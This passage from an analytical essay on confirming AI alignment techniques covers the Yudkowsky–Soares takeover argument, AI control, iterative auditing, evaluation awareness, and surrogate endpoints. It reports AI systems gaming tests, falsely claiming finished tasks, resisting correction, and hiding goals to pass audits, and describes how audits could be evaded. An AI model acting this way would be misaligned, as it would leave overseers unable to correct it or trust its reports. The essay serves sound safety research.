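In a proper confirmatory trial, a developer would train two models that differ only in the technique, assign users to them at random, and compare the models on an outcome that was not used in training. This is feasible for a late and inexpensive training step, and companies already run A/B tests on such updates. Testing a technique applied during pretraining would require paying for a second frontier model. The trial would also give some users a model that the developer expects to behave worse, and detecting rare failures would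 take enormous numbers of conversations. Still, a confirmatory stage is possible in principle for common and recoverable failures such as sycophancy.

### The argument that no test can confirm a technique

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no such trial is available for the failure they fear most, in which an AI takes control of the world and kills everyone. Applied to alignment techniques, their argument has three premises.

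1. Developers can safely test a technique only on models that could not take over. If it fails on a model that could, nobody gets a second try.
2. The models for which the technique matters most could take over if they tried.
3. The difference between these models and all the weaker ones may defeat a technique that worked on every weaker one.

Therefore, no series of successful tests can confirm the technique for the models that matter most. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to launching a rocket. Engineers can learn a great deal from simulations and ground tests, but after launch they can adjust very little, and flight involves conditions they could not fully reproduce beforehand.

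Rocket engineers often lose several rockets before one flies, and they can build another after each failure. They also have theories that predict how a part will behave in conditions they have not yet reproduced. Alignment researchers mostly lack such theories, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a comparable failure would leave them no chance to try again.

The premise about safe testing is close to true by definition, but it can be disputed. AI control researchers design safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and restricted access, to prevent even a badly misaligned model from doing severe harm. If the safeguards held, developers could test a technique on a very capable model without risking severe harm if the technique failed. The tested models would not have to be too weak to take over in general, only unable to do so under the safeguards. However, a capable model might realise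 it was confined and behave well for that reason. The test would then be safe but would not show how the model acts when it is free.

Few people who reply to the argument dispute that some future models could take over. They may doubt that it makes sense to treat those models as a single agent, or expect the ability to arrive one skill at a time, with hacking and biology, for example, coming years apart. But they usually grant that if the AI systems running much of the economy all turned malicious at once, the damage could be almost unlimited.

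Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the difference between weak and strong models could make the technique fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could. They argue that a weak model would fail if it tried to take over, so trying is a bad plan whatever its goals are, but it might be a good plan for a strong enough model. Tests on weak models never try the technique on a model that would gain from betrayal.

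The conclusion that nobody can run a confirmatory test requires only that current methods may fail. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these methods to fail, a stronger claim that requires additional arguments. A reader can reject their forecast and still accept the conclusion about testing.

### Gradual growth and visible failures

One reply is that models become dangerous gradually. Between a model that leaks private data when someone tricks it and a model that could kill everyone, there are many others, each somewhat more capable than the last and each in real use. Researchers therefore only have to extrapolate from one generation to the next, see what happens and adjust.

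People who give this reply also expect bad tendencies to grow gradually. If models were becoming more inclined to deceive their developers or resist correction, some would try it clumsily and cause limited harm long before any could succeed on a large scale. They grant that things could still go badly if developers ignored these warnings. They also accept that the most dangerous models are off limits for testing, but deny that these models differ enough from their predecessors to make a technique fail without anyone noticing.

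A related reply is that researchers can watch which methods keep working as models grow. A technique that has held up through ten generations of models is more likely to work on the next than one that has weakened from one generation to another. This reply also denies that a technique could fail without warning, but it relies on a record of measurements rather than a claim about how models develop. Parts of such a record already exist, including the successes of Chen and colleagues on somewhat larger models and the weak-to-strong result on Claude Sonnet 4.

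Both replies depend on failures being visible, and here the critics have a good point. If tests find less misbehaviour in each generation, the technique may be getting better with scale or the tests may be missing more, and we can't tell which from the record alone. Suppose that tests find misbehaviour in 8 per cent of cases in one generation, then 4, 2 and 1 per cent in the next three. The same numbers would appear if the true rate stayed at 10 per cent while the share of misbehaviour that the tests caught fell from 80 per cent to 40, 20 and 10.

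The problem is worse for models that hide their goals on purpose. Suppose models above some level of capability can do this reliably, and only models far above that level could take over. Models between the two levels would appear well-behaved whether or not the technique worked. Researchers could study goal-hiding only in models too weak to do it well, and those models may differ in important ways from the ones that succeed.

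For that to happen, a misaligned model would have to pass up every small opportunity and wait, perhaps for a later generation of models to act in its place. Defenders of the gradual view find this implausible, since it assumes that the model cares about almost nothing except taking over and regards its successors as allies. If misaligned models are impatient, or want different things from each other, some should reveal their misalignment. Whether they would wait seems to be the main point of disagreement, and there isn't much evidence on it. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case for low risk that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

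### Bumpers

Another response is to give up on confirming techniques and concentrate on catching their failures. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes this approach. Developers train a model with the best techniques they have and audit it at several points, using many methods in parallel. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in fine-tuning, change something and train again. They repeat this until the audits find nothing, then release the model and monitor it closely. Warning signs found after release can lead them to look for a cause again.

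Claude 3.7 is an early and limited example. Tests of partly trained versions found reward hacking on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly corrected it by adjusting the model's fine-tuning.

The plan assumes that the loop will end after a reasonably small number of rounds and that a model that comes through it is very probably aligned. Anthropic defends the second assumption by arguing that, although no single audit is reliable, about half a dozen good ones would be very hard to evade together. To do so, a misaligned model would have to keep any trace of its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal activity that researchers can read, and tell real opportunities apart from many artificial ones.

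How far to trust a model that passes depends on how often training goes wrong in the first place. Let *p* be the share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model, and *m* the chance that such a model gets past every audit. If the audits never reject a good model,

P(misaligned, given that it passed) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

If six independent audits each catch half of all misaligned models, the chance *m* that a misaligned model passes all six is 1/64. When half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, a model that passes has about a 1.5 per cent chance of being misaligned. That chance rises to 12 per cent when 90 per cent of attempts produce a misaligned model, and to 61 per cent when 99 per cent do. A developer who needed a hundred attempts to get a model that passed should therefore be much more worried about that model than a developer who needed two.

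Real audits are not independent, which makes *m* larger. The loop can also increase *m*, because in each round developers change the training until a particular warning sign goes away, which might not remove its cause. Anthropic acknowledges this selection pressure, but thinks developers with excellent and varied audits might run the loop thousands of times without much harm. With two or three audits and bad luck, it thinks a handful of rounds could produce a model that evades them.

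The bumpers plan contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a failure on a dangerous model has to be final. Under the plan, developers get a second try if audits and monitoring catch the problem before it does irreversible harm. But this is claimed only for early systems at about the level of human experts. Anthropic expects that alignment will become harder for models that reason far better than people, and that these models may find ways around the audits that no human tester thought of. It largely concedes the argument for those models, and hopes that trustworthy human-level AI researchers will have found something better by then.

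The audits are also alignment techniques. Researchers have checked them on weaker models and on models with planted flaws, so whatever might defeat a training technique in a more capable model might also defeat the audits. The essay proposes testing this by having researchers who know all the audits try to build a misaligned model that gets past them. If they succeed, the audits need work, but if they fail, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because they tried only a few of the many possible misaligned models.

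Adjusting a model until it appears safe can serve as a release gate for that model, but even complete success would not validate a technique, because the process yields one particular model after an unknown number of adjustments. Anthropic acknowledges this and expects our understanding of alignment to resemble today's machine-learning engineering more than today's aerospace engineering.

### Extrapolating from weaker models

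*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines the hope that human-level AI researchers will take over the problem. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, developers release the model, and it joins the work on its successor. The plan puts the gradual view into practice, since each step has to cross only a small gap.

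Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could fail even if none of the agents doing it is trying to sabotage it. Researchers can't directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced model, because that would mean putting the model where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. They have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests and model organisms, and then judge how well the results apply to the real model. People are often bad at this kind of judgement. In most sciences later experiments correct such mistakes, but here an overoptimistic assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

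Combining the evidence is also hard because studies can share a false assumption. Suppose that ten studies each halve the odds that a model has a hidden objective, starting from even odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose they all rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that they are worthless if it is. The probability is then about 9 per cent, even if no individual study contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research, because copies of one model have the same training and so are likely to make the same errors.

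Theirs is the only response here that denies none of Yudkowsky and Soares's premises. It supports the premise that developers can't safely test the dangerous models, and it gives a more mundane reason why a technique might fail on them. Researchers may have misread the results on weaker models, which could happen even if the model isn't waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

At present, they point out, researchers can reliably test alignment techniques only on models that are weaker than people, and these are unusually easy to assess. Such models often write down their intentions in their reasoning or deceive in obvious ways. A technique could therefore look good partly because of the models it was tested on. Behaviour also seems to get worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely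 reported finishing the task in 29 per cent of samples. So a good record on tasks that people can check may not predict behaviour on tasks that they can't.

Bowkis and colleagues leave open the possibility that the problem can be solved. One approach would be to develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict how a model will behave on tasks nobody can score. Another would be to find ways to break a judgement that is too hard for people into parts they can check.

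Researchers could test methods of the second kind now, on tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't. Non-experts would use the method to judge an AI's work, and experts would supply the right answers. If the non-experts were often confident and wrong, the method would be a bad choice for supervising superhuman models. Good results would justify more trust in the method, but they might not carry over to models that can fool experts too.

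## Candidate efficacy endpoints and why none is agreed

Experts can supply the right answers for some tests of AI supervision, but most alignment questions have no answer key. Researchers therefore have to choose an outcome to measure, and they have not agreed on one.

### What an endpoint has to do

A usable efficacy endpoint must meet three requirements. People must be able to observe it in time for the gate decision without causing the harm they want to prevent. It must matter in itself or reliably track something that does. Different judges must reach the same verdict from the same evidence.

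Death is a good endpoint for a heart drug trial because it meets all of these requirements, although it may take years to observe. Cholesterol is quicker to measure, and two laboratories will usually agree on it, but it matters mainly because it is supposed to track heart disease.

Some AI tasks have an excellent endpoint. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs. They contrast this with driving a car "safely and comfortably". Alignment is much more like the driving task. Developers might score a driving model on how closely it imitates human drivers, but the model can improve its average score by predicting routine driving better while handling rare hazards worse.

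### Six candidates

The table sets six possible endpoints against the three requirements.

| Candidate | Observable safely and in time? | Matters, or tracks what matters? | Do judges agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gap closed | Yes | Only if the questions resemble real use | Yes, once they settle on a benchmark |
| Misbehaviour rate in audits | Yes | Fairly well, unless the model recognises the audit | Partly: auditors and scoring differ |
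| Finding a planted flaw | Yes | Only if real flaws resemble planted ones | Yes, there is an answer key |
| Deception rate on real traffic | Only once people use the model | Yes, for everyday deception | Partly: lies and mistakes look alike |
| Incidents in use | Only after the harm | Yes | Mostly, for serious incidents |
| Expert judgement | Yes | Depends on the experts' evidence | Often not |

One candidate endpoint is how much of a benchmark gap a technique closes, the score that Chen and colleagues' agents tried to raise. It is easy to measure and repeatable, but it misses whatever the benchmark's questions leave out, and it becomes less informative as models improve. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which could barely separate the best models because their scores were so close. A technique that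 doesn't work could also pass because its training data happened to resemble the benchmark, or by luck. The survey also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The misbehaviour rate in audits covers situations that are not on a fixed list of questions. But the worst behaviour an auditor finds is only a lower bound on what the model might do, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

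An audit's result also depends on effort. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of drawing out some behaviour, an auditor who makes ten attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, while one who makes 500 almost certainly will. The Consensus cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 released AI systems, and many of those systems would probably have passed a short audit. A technique could pass because it taught the model to recognise auditors, or because the auditor stopped too early.

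Success at finding a planted flaw can serve as an endpoint only for techniques that look for problems, such as hidden-goal audits. Judges agree on whether an audit found the flaw, but the audit could pass by detecting traces of the planting and still miss flaws that arise in other ways.

The deception rate on real traffic is the share of ordinary conversations in which a model deceives the user. It largely avoids the artificiality of tests, and developers already have the tools to collect this kind of data. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report released with the model, Anthropic staff screened 250,000 transcripts from early use for signs of apparent distress and found them in 1,195 (0.48 per cent).

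Deception is harder to count. The Consensus describes dishonesty as asserting something contrary to what the system internally "believes", so a judge needs to know more than whether a statement is false. Small error rates in screening can also hide a technique's effect. Suppose 0.1 per cent of 250,000 conversations contain deception, and a screening program catches every case but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest conversations. It flags about 250 real cases and 2,500 false ones. If a technique then halves the true rate, the number of flags falls by less than 5 per cent.

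Ordinary traffic also contains few of the high-stakes situations that worry researchers most. A technique that made a model's lies harder to detect would lower the measured rate, just as making the model more honest would.

Incidents in use matter in themselves, but their count can stay at zero even if a technique does nothing. The count can also lag behind the problem. The Consensus describes research on a ChatGPT discussion forum, where posts about emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. An incident log built from news reports would have missed the problem during those months.

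Expert judgement can combine all this evidence and catch problems that nobody thought to measure, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, but experts differ. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the same model, could not rule out that its low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", as Fortune (2025) reported. These statements are compatible, but they support different decisions, the first to pass the model and the second to wait. A technique could also pass because its developers present the evidence well, or because the experts know too little to spot a problem.

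### What people mean by alignment

Part of the disagreement is about what an endpoint should measure. The Consensus notes that researchers define alignment in many ways, some of them incompatible. A common definition covers a system's goals, values and behaviour. But scientists still largely don't know what goals or values today's models have, if any, so in practice most researchers study only whether a model behaves as intended.

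People who use the word "alignment" may want a model to follow instructions, to have good values, or at least not to try to seize power. These aims can conflict. Suppose a manager tells a company's AI agent to delete records that an investigator has requested. One model deletes them, a second refuses and explains why, and a third copies them to an outside server and locks the manager out. An evaluator who wants instructions followed would pass only the first. One who wants good values would pass the second, and some would defend the third. One who is mainly worried about AI taking control would fail only the third.

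A technique that made the obedient model refuse would therefore count as a failure, a success or no change, depending on the definition, and more careful measurement would not settle the disagreement.

"As intended" also doesn't specify whose intentions count. A developer, a user and the public may want different things from the same model. The Consensus calls disagreement about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable", but notes that societies settle disputes by accepted means such as voting. Researchers could likewise adopt an endpoint by convention without first agreeing on a philosophy.

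The Consensus's chapters on assessing risk, building systems and controlling them name no agreed measure of alignment. They describe the science of evaluating models' tendencies as not fully mature and warn that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour. They instead ask evaluators to document what they did, including the version of the system, the task, how they tried to draw out the behaviour, what counted as success, and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk.

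Ulurmak and Kurban looked for a broad safety protocol that developers applied consistently across ten leading models, and found none. Existing benchmarks standardise parts of safety testing, such as checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, but organisations still choose different attacks, judges and numbers of attempts. If researchers had agreed on a measure, one of these two documents would very probably have named it.

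### Karnofsky's four difficulties

Even people who agree on a definition may be unable to measure what it describes. Holden Karnofsky gave four reasons for this in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes, 2022). He wished AI safety research were more like car safety research, where test crashes give a fairly good idea of what happens in a real one and most faults appear while the stakes are low. He put drug testing in the same group, because results in the laboratory, in animals and in people each predict the next stage reasonably well.

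Karnofsky calls the first difficulty the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators concluded that he had doped throughout his career. If researchers change a model's training and then catch it deceiving people less often, it may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when it would get caught. Audits and traffic screening would show an improvement in all three cases. Karnofsky adds that a model that deceives only when it expects to get away with it could still be useful if developers audited widely enough.

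The King Lear problem is that good behaviour under human control may not last once the model has power. In the play, Lear's daughters flatter him until he gives up the throne. Karnofsky also compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the cars gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Testers can check a car by driving it on a road, but nobody should check a model by giving it a real chance to take over.

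The lab mice problem is that the systems researchers most need to study do not exist yet, so they have to work on weaker ones. This difficulty has eased somewhat. Karnofsky wrote that few models seemed to deceive their supervisors, whereas the Consensus reports strategic dishonesty in recent frontier systems. Researchers can now count instances of real deception, though perhaps only of the clumsier kind.

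The last difficulty, the first contact problem, concerns AI far more capable than people. A method that worked on human-level systems could fail on such an AI without any visible sign, because the AI might appear honest while preparing to act against its developers. An endpoint that relies on people recognising bad behaviour would fail at the same time.

Karnofsky illustrates these difficulties with one analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. Some candidates want to help, some want to please the child, and some want to steal the money. All of them could do well in the interview. Experts judging a model face the same problem when it understands more than they do.

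His argument is strongest for failures that a model might hide. People could measure visible failures, such as GPT-4o's flattery, fairly well without solving any of the four problems.

### Evaluation awareness

The Lance Armstrong and King Lear problems already exist in one respect, because models often recognise that they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from mentioning it in written reasoning and from acting on it. Counting remarks such as "This appears to be a test" can therefore miss awareness that the model doesn't put into words, and doesn't show whether the awareness changed its behaviour.

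Some evaluators have stopped trusting their own tests for this reason. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It explained, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the model often remarked on being tested and probably recognised the tests at other times too. The Consensus reports that Apollo Research reached a similar conclusion about its evaluations of Claude 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment.

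Anthropic tried to measure the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Researchers suppressed them with activation steering, which changes a chosen pattern in the network's internal activity while it runs. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. A later account by Google DeepMind's interpretability team puts the rate of misaligned behaviour at 0 per cent in the ordinary tests and roughly 8 per cent with steering.

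If a gate allowed misbehaviour in up to 5 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 would pass without steering and fail with it, at 8 per cent. The higher figure may not be the true rate, because steering may alter more than awareness. The pattern that researchers removed could overlap with concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case steering might have caused some of the increase. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check.

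The explanation for the gap is also uncertain. Anthropic points out that the model need not have been deceiving anyone, because recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles. In every version of the experiment, Sonnet 4.5 did at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and usually better. A model could therefore pass a criterion based on improvement over earlier models but fail one based on a fixed limit.

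The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness of being tested was not the main reason for the better scores. The model also improved in situations that could easily arise in real use, which it could not have identified as tests. This is good evidence that some of the improvement was real, but it is weaker evidence of improvement in blackmail and sabotage scenarios, which are much easier to recognise as tests.

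Results for other models are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, though the effect on its behaviour has so far been modest. Test results can still be useful when a model recognises the test, but evaluators need to estimate how much that recognition changed the result, and an estimate for one model may not apply to another.

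### A long-term goal and a proxy task

Researchers who can't measure what they care about can try to choose a good stand-in. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed pairing a "North Star" with a proxy task. The North Star is the real goal, such as catching a model that secretly works against its developers. The proxy task is an objective test that researchers can run on today's models. They should choose a task where success would make them more confident of progress towards the goal.

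The proposal came partly from the team's own mistakes. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and had judged its progress largely by how accurately these parts reconstructed the original activity. It found designs that improved accuracy, but it could not tell how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would allow anyone to do.

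Practical tasks were more informative. The team predicted that detectors built from these parts would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It then gave the tools lower priority, though it still considers them useful for exploring a model. This was in effect a gate decision that the reconstruction score could not have supported.

The main objection is that a proxy can diverge from the goal as people optimise for it. As the team itself points out, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, and to replace the proxy when they do. One critic replied that the proposal doesn't specify who should do this, how often, or how they would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal.

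Another critic worries that work which improves understanding without improving a score will lose support. The proposal has a fairly good answer, since a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers might use their explanation of a model to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

Drift is the harder problem, particularly for a gate. Replacing a bad proxy halfway through is sensible in exploratory research, but a team that does so during a gate test can avoid an unwelcome result. It would be better to keep the proxy fixed for that test and reconsider it before the next one, even if that means retesting techniques that passed under the old proxy.

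### Judging success on held-out proxies

Drift may be easier to notice with many proxies than with one. In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed describing the intended behaviour through many specific requirements. Developers would train a model on some of them and judge it on others it had not seen.

Each requirement has a loss *ℓ*, which measures how badly the model does, a distribution *D* of situations in which to test it, and a threshold *τ*, the highest acceptable average loss. For a model *h*, the aim is to minimise

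P( average of *ℓ*(*h*, *x*) over situations *x* from *D* > *τ* )

where the probability is over requirements drawn at random from the collection. In words, this is the chance that the model violates a randomly chosen requirement. Doing better than the threshold earns no extra credit. A self-driving car therefore can't make up for hitting obstacles by imitating human drivers more closely on an empty road.

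Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing is enough. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and testers want to catch any model that misses the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 5 per cent of the requirements. By their formula, testers can draw 120 requirements at random, test each in 35 fresh situations, and accept the model only if it passes all 120. This procedure would accept such a model at most 5 per cent of the time.

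This is far more demanding than current practice. Chen and colleagues, for example, held out one benchmark for each failure. The guarantee also holds only if developers finish the model before the test. If they use the results to adjust the model or choose between versions, they generally need new requirements. Because the calculation concerns a single model, researchers evaluating a technique would have to compare models trained with and without it.

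The guarantee holds only for the chosen collection of requirements. If the requirements are near-copies, or all omit the same danger, passing 120 of them proves much less than it seems to. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but acknowledge that the agent might share blind spots with the model under test. A model that behaved well because it recognised every requirement as a test would also pass. The proposal gives researchers a rigorous way to test whether good behaviour extends beyond the training requirements, but they would still have to agree on which requirements to include.

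### One endpoint or one for each failure

A universal endpoint would put every technique on the same scale. Researchers could then compare a method for reducing flattery with one for preventing sabotage, and developers could not report only the measure that looked best. It could also reveal harmful side effects. Cardiologists sometimes count deaths from any cause, because a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes fatal bleeding may not save any lives. Alignment techniques can have similar trade-offs. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses that were too discouraging or moralising.

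A single score needs weights for different kinds of failure. Suppose a technique cuts the rate of flattery from 20 to 10 per cent but raises the rate of sabotage from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The plain average of the two rates falls by almost half, but many people would consider the result disastrous. Others might accept it if the sabotage was trivial. People who disagree about what alignment means will also disagree about the weights, so a universal endpoint would not settle their dispute.

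Separate endpoints avoid much of this. Two people with different ideas of alignment can still agree that a model gave in to a user's mistaken belief, or followed an instruction hidden in a web page. Each failure can also have a test that suits it, such as fixed questions for one and a long audit for another. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly recommend reporting capability, safety behaviour and developers' disclosures separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

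Using several endpoints makes a chance success more likely. If a useless technique has a 5 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one. A team should therefore name the failure it is trying to fix before it starts. Separate endpoints can also miss problems that nobody listed, so even a narrow technique needs a broad check for new harm.

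On balance, separate endpoints are the better choice for now. Researchers could probably agree fairly soon on how to measure common, visible failures such as sycophancy and prompt injection. Agreement on how to measure covert power seeking is much further off, because a model that is good at hiding it would score the same on every candidate endpoint as a model that never seeks power.

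## When a measurable stand-in can replace the outcome of interest

Even for a visible failure such as sycophancy, a benchmark or audit score is a surrogate endpoint, like cholesterol in a heart-drug trial. Developers ultimately want to know how often the released model will flatter real users, and they hope a technique that improves the score will also reduce that flattery.

### The CAST trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to prevent deaths as well. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes how the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in 1,498 patients with at least six extra beats an hour. Investigators first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then gave 755 patients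 either encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo.

After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5 per cent), according to Journal Watch (1991). About two-thirds of the deaths came from heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators stopped both drugs early and went on to test a third in CAST II. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that this trial also ended early because more of the treated patients died.

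A trial that counted only extra heartbeats would have supported using encainide and flecainide. This surrogate was correlated with death, a plausible mechanism linked the two, and the drugs reduced the number of extra beats.

### Prentice's criterion

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict rule for calling a measure a "surrogate". A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

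To make this checkable, write *Z* for the treatment a patient receives, *S* for the surrogate and *Y* for the true outcome. Prentice works with death rates over time, but in simplified form the two conditions are

P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

P(*Y* | *S*) ≠ P(*Y*)

The top line means that once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict the outcome any better. The bottom line means that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome.

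Extra heartbeats met the second condition but not the first. If they had met both, a patient who had few extra beats because of flecainide would have faced the same risk of death as a similar patient who had few without the drug. The drugs evidently affected the risk of death through something other than the extra beats.

Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding the rule is. Researchers wanted to judge screening programmes by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer, because counting deaths takes much longer. This works only if screening makes no difference to the risk of death among women with an advanced diagnosis or among women without one. A narrow definition of "advanced" would exclude some dangerous cancers, so screening could prevent deaths that were not reflected in the count. A broad definition would include cancers at such different stages that screened and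 unscreened women with an advanced diagnosis would have different risks of death.

A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Prentice points out that blood pressure might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Molenberghs (2002) notes that the conditions for showing that a surrogate is valid are not straightforward to verify, and that they match Prentice's definition exactly only when the endpoints are yes-or-no.

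### From one trial to many

Prentice's criterion is about patients within a trial. To rely on a surrogate for its next drug, a company needs to know whether the drugs that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. It can plot each past trial as a point, with the effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a rising line, a new drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Statisticians call this trial-level surrogacy.

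Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the idea to products built on language models. Companies change these products constantly, for instance by rewriting a prompt or swapping the model, and want to release some changes based on an offline evaluation, without waiting for an A/B test on users. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, treats each change as a trial and separates four claims that people might mean by calling an evaluation "valid".

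| Level | What it requires | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The evaluation scores single answers as people would | Agreement between an AI judge and human raters |
| Cross-system | The evaluation ranks different models as people would | Benchmark scores compared with human preferences |
| Unit | Within one trial, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate (Prentice's criterion) | Both measures taken on the same users |
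| Trial | Across many changes, the effect on the evaluation predicts the effect on users | Many past changes with both effects measured |

Developers usually check an evaluation at the output or cross-system level, but the decision to release a change depends on the trial level. An offline evaluation usually can't be checked at the unit level, because it scores a model's answers while the outcome concerns users.

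Schultzberg proves with two invented examples that unit-level and trial-level surrogacy are also logically independent. In one, every change raises users' scores by either 1 or 2 points, and within each change the score fully accounts for the outcome. But a coin toss for each change determines whether a higher score helps or harms users. Prentice's criterion holds for every change, yet the chance of harm is 50 per cent whether scores rise by 1 point or 2.

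In the other example, each change shifts the score and the outcome by the same amount, but all other influences on a user's score are unrelated to that user's outcome. A change's effect on the score therefore predicts its effect on the outcome perfectly. Prentice's criterion still fails, because two users with the same score have different expected outcomes if only one of them received the change.

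### How noise hides a good surrogate

Schultzberg's running example is an AI agent that answers customer-support requests. The evaluation measures the share of sampled replies that resolve the problem correctly. The real outcome is the share of customers whose problem stays resolved for seven days without help from a person. All effects are in percentage points, and the numbers are illustrative.

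| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a change on the evaluation | *μ*ₛ | 0.5 |
| Variance of the true evaluation effects | *V*ₛ | 4 |
| Noise variance of a measured evaluation effect | *N*ₛ | 1 |
| Average effect of a change on the real outcome | *μ*ᵧ | 0.05 |
| Variance of the true real effects | *V*ᵧ | 0.09 |
| Noise variance of an effect measured in an A/B test | *N*ᵧ | 0.09 |
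| Share of variance in real effects that evaluation effects explain | *R*² | 0.6 |

The last quantity, *R*², is the square of the correlation between the two true effects. If *C* is their covariance, which measures how far they move together,

*R*² = *C*² / (*V*ₛ × *V*ᵧ)

so *C*² = 0.6 × 4 × 0.09 = 0.216. A company never sees the true effects, because it runs each evaluation on a limited number of tasks and each A/B test on a limited number of users. If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, they add to both variances but leave the covariance alone. The *R*² that the company calculates from its records is therefore

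*C*² / ((*V*ₛ + *N*ₛ)(*V*ᵧ + *N*ᵧ)) = 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

The evaluation is no worse than before, but it now appears to explain 24 per cent of the variance instead of 60. A team that didn't allow for noise might drop a useful surrogate. Subtracting the known noise from each variance before calculating *R*² corrects for this.

The subtraction can also make the surrogate look better than it is, which is the more dangerous error. This happens when the team scores the same user sessions that its A/B test measures, because the two errors are then correlated. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, errors with a correlation of 0.5 raised the estimated *R*² from 0.6 to 0.98.

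An AI judge adds a different kind of error, which larger samples can't remove. If the judge recognises good answers three percentage points less often when they come in the new version's style, a real improvement of 2 points on the evaluation can appear as a loss of 0.25. Alignment researchers who use a model to score audits run the same risk if a technique changes the style of the answers.

### Ship, test or kill

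Schultzberg turns the corrected relationship into a rule with three outcomes. The company ships a change if the evaluation gain is large enough that the risk of a zero or negative real effect is below a chosen limit. It drops the change if the evaluation result is bad enough that the chance of a positive real effect is below the same limit. It runs an A/B test on every other change.

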